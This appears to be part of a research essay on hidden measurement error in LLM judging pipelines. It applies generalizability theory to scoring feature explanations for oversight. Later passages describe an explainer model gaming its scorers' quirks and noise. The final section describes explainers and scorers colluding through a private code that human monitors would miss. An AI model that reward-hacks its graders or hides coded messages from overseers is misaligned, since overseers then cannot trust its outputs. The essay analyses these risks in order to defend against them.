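*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to pipelines that use language models to label or grade text. In the clearest case, three models judged responses to 141 safety prompts as safe or unsafe. Each model judged every response eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

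Disagreement between judges over particular responses made up 43.9% of the variance, while the wording of the instructions made up about 4%. The wordings were all close paraphrases by one model, so researchers who write their own instructions would probably see more variation from wording. Using a single judge would have raised the variance of the final estimate by 55%. This projection leaves out differences in judges' average severity, so it understates the added error when the absolute scores matter.

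The results also suggest little reason to pay for more than three judges and three wordings. Compared with one judge and one wording, that combination cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

Better judges may not remove the disagreement. In a smaller follow-up, disagreement accounted for 60.6% of the variance among three leading commercial models, compared with 23.8% among the original three. Because these are shares of the total, part of the increase could come from other sources of variance shrinking, but the result gives no evidence that capable scorers are interchangeable.

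In Messing's simulation of studies that ignore these sources of error, a conventional 95% confidence interval contained the true value in 42% of small samples and 7% of large ones. Adding items narrows the interval but does not reduce the error from using one judge and one prompt. A study that scored 10,000 features with one scorer would have the same problem if it claimed to describe scorers in general.

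On one task, Messing could compare the results with human judgement. Three models and nine people judged which country 50 texts favoured. Pipelines with a single judge, prompt and temperature were right 66% to 84% of the time, and 77.7% on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures was right 80% of the time and beat 73% of the single pipelines. The gain over the average pipeline is small, but a researcher without human labels couldn't have known which single pipelines did better. Accuracy was lower on texts where the pipelines disagreed more (a correlation of −0.68). This suggests having people first check the features on which scorers disagree most.

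A small pilot may be enough to plan the main study. Messing took 30 items and three wordings from a larger data set on political ideology and found the same main sources of variance as in the full data. The variance projected from this subset was within 5.8% of the true figure for pairwise comparisons, but 25.5% too low for ratings.

### Matching the design to the decision

Scores can serve oversight in at least three ways, and each needs something different from the design.

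A team that ranks features because it can inspect only the 50 clearest needs a stable order. If the same scorers grade every feature, the relative coefficient applies. The team should spend its budget on more samples and on a few different scorers, to average out each scorer's bias toward or against particular features. It doesn't need human anchors to set the overall level of the scores.

Suppose a team will use a feature to monitor a model only if its explanation scores at least 0.80. The absolute coefficient applies to this decision. With the invented components, a score from one scorer and one sample has a standard error of 0.14, so a feature with a long-run average of 0.85 will fail about 36% of the time. With three scorers and five samples, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the feature will fail about 23% of the time.

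A lower standard error doesn't show that 0.80 is the right pass mark. To check that, the team needs to compare the pass-or-fail decisions with human results on the anchor features and report false passes and false fails separately, as Zhu recommended after testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on science answers. The team also has to decide what to do with unusable replies. At a pass mark of five elements, Haiku was correct on 92.8% of the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts. Counting the other 30 answers as errors reduces this to 79.5%.

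An explainer that is rewarded with a scorer's scores can learn that scorer's quirks. It can also gain from noise alone if it submits several drafts. Suppose it writes ten equally good drafts and the scorer tests each on a new sample. If the sample and error variances total 0.012, the highest score will be about 0.17 too high on average. Testing each draft on five samples reduces this to about 0.08.

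Messing calculated a similar effect for benchmarks. A developer can gain 0.26 points on a five-point scale by submitting ten equally good models and reporting only the best score. Differences in judges' average severity account for 73% of the variance behind this gain. The 0.26 figure assumes that a new judge grades each submission. If one judge grades all ten, its severity shifts every score equally and doesn't contribute to the gain. The remaining 27% of the variance would produce a gain of about 0.14 points.

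The winning draft should therefore get a new score, using snippets and a scorer family that were not used to select it. Rotating scorers during training would reduce the reward for learning one scorer's quirks, although the explainer could still raise its score by exploiting a quirk they all share. Shuffled explanations can reveal one such problem, because their scores should stay near chance throughout training, as in Chen's test. If they rise, the explainer has learned to help the scorer without describing the feature.

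### Limits of the design

When all the scorers share a bias, its effect on the scores still looks like a difference in quality. Anand's comparison of news summaries shows that a ranking can be much more reliable than it is accurate. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability of the systems' ranking from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The human anchors can expose a shared bias only on the features that people test, and only if those people don't share it.

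Four developers are also a small sample. The design can measure how these eight models differ, but it gives only a rough idea of how a ninth would behave. Anand found that open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, so adding more models from the same families is a poor substitute for adding new families.

The estimates no longer apply once a model changes. The anchor features and their original explanations should stay fixed so that both versions can score them before the switch. If the old version is no longer available, only the human scores can connect the old results to the new ones.

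Finally, the model assumes that explainers and scorers do not coordinate. An explainer must write one explanation without knowing who will score it, and every scorer must receive that exact text. A private code shared by related models would appear as a family gain, and having an unrelated model paraphrase the explanations might remove the code. A code that all the families had learned from one another's published text would raise every model's scores but leave g at zero. Human scorers would then do worse with the explanations than the models did, but they would also do worse if they were less skilled at the task.
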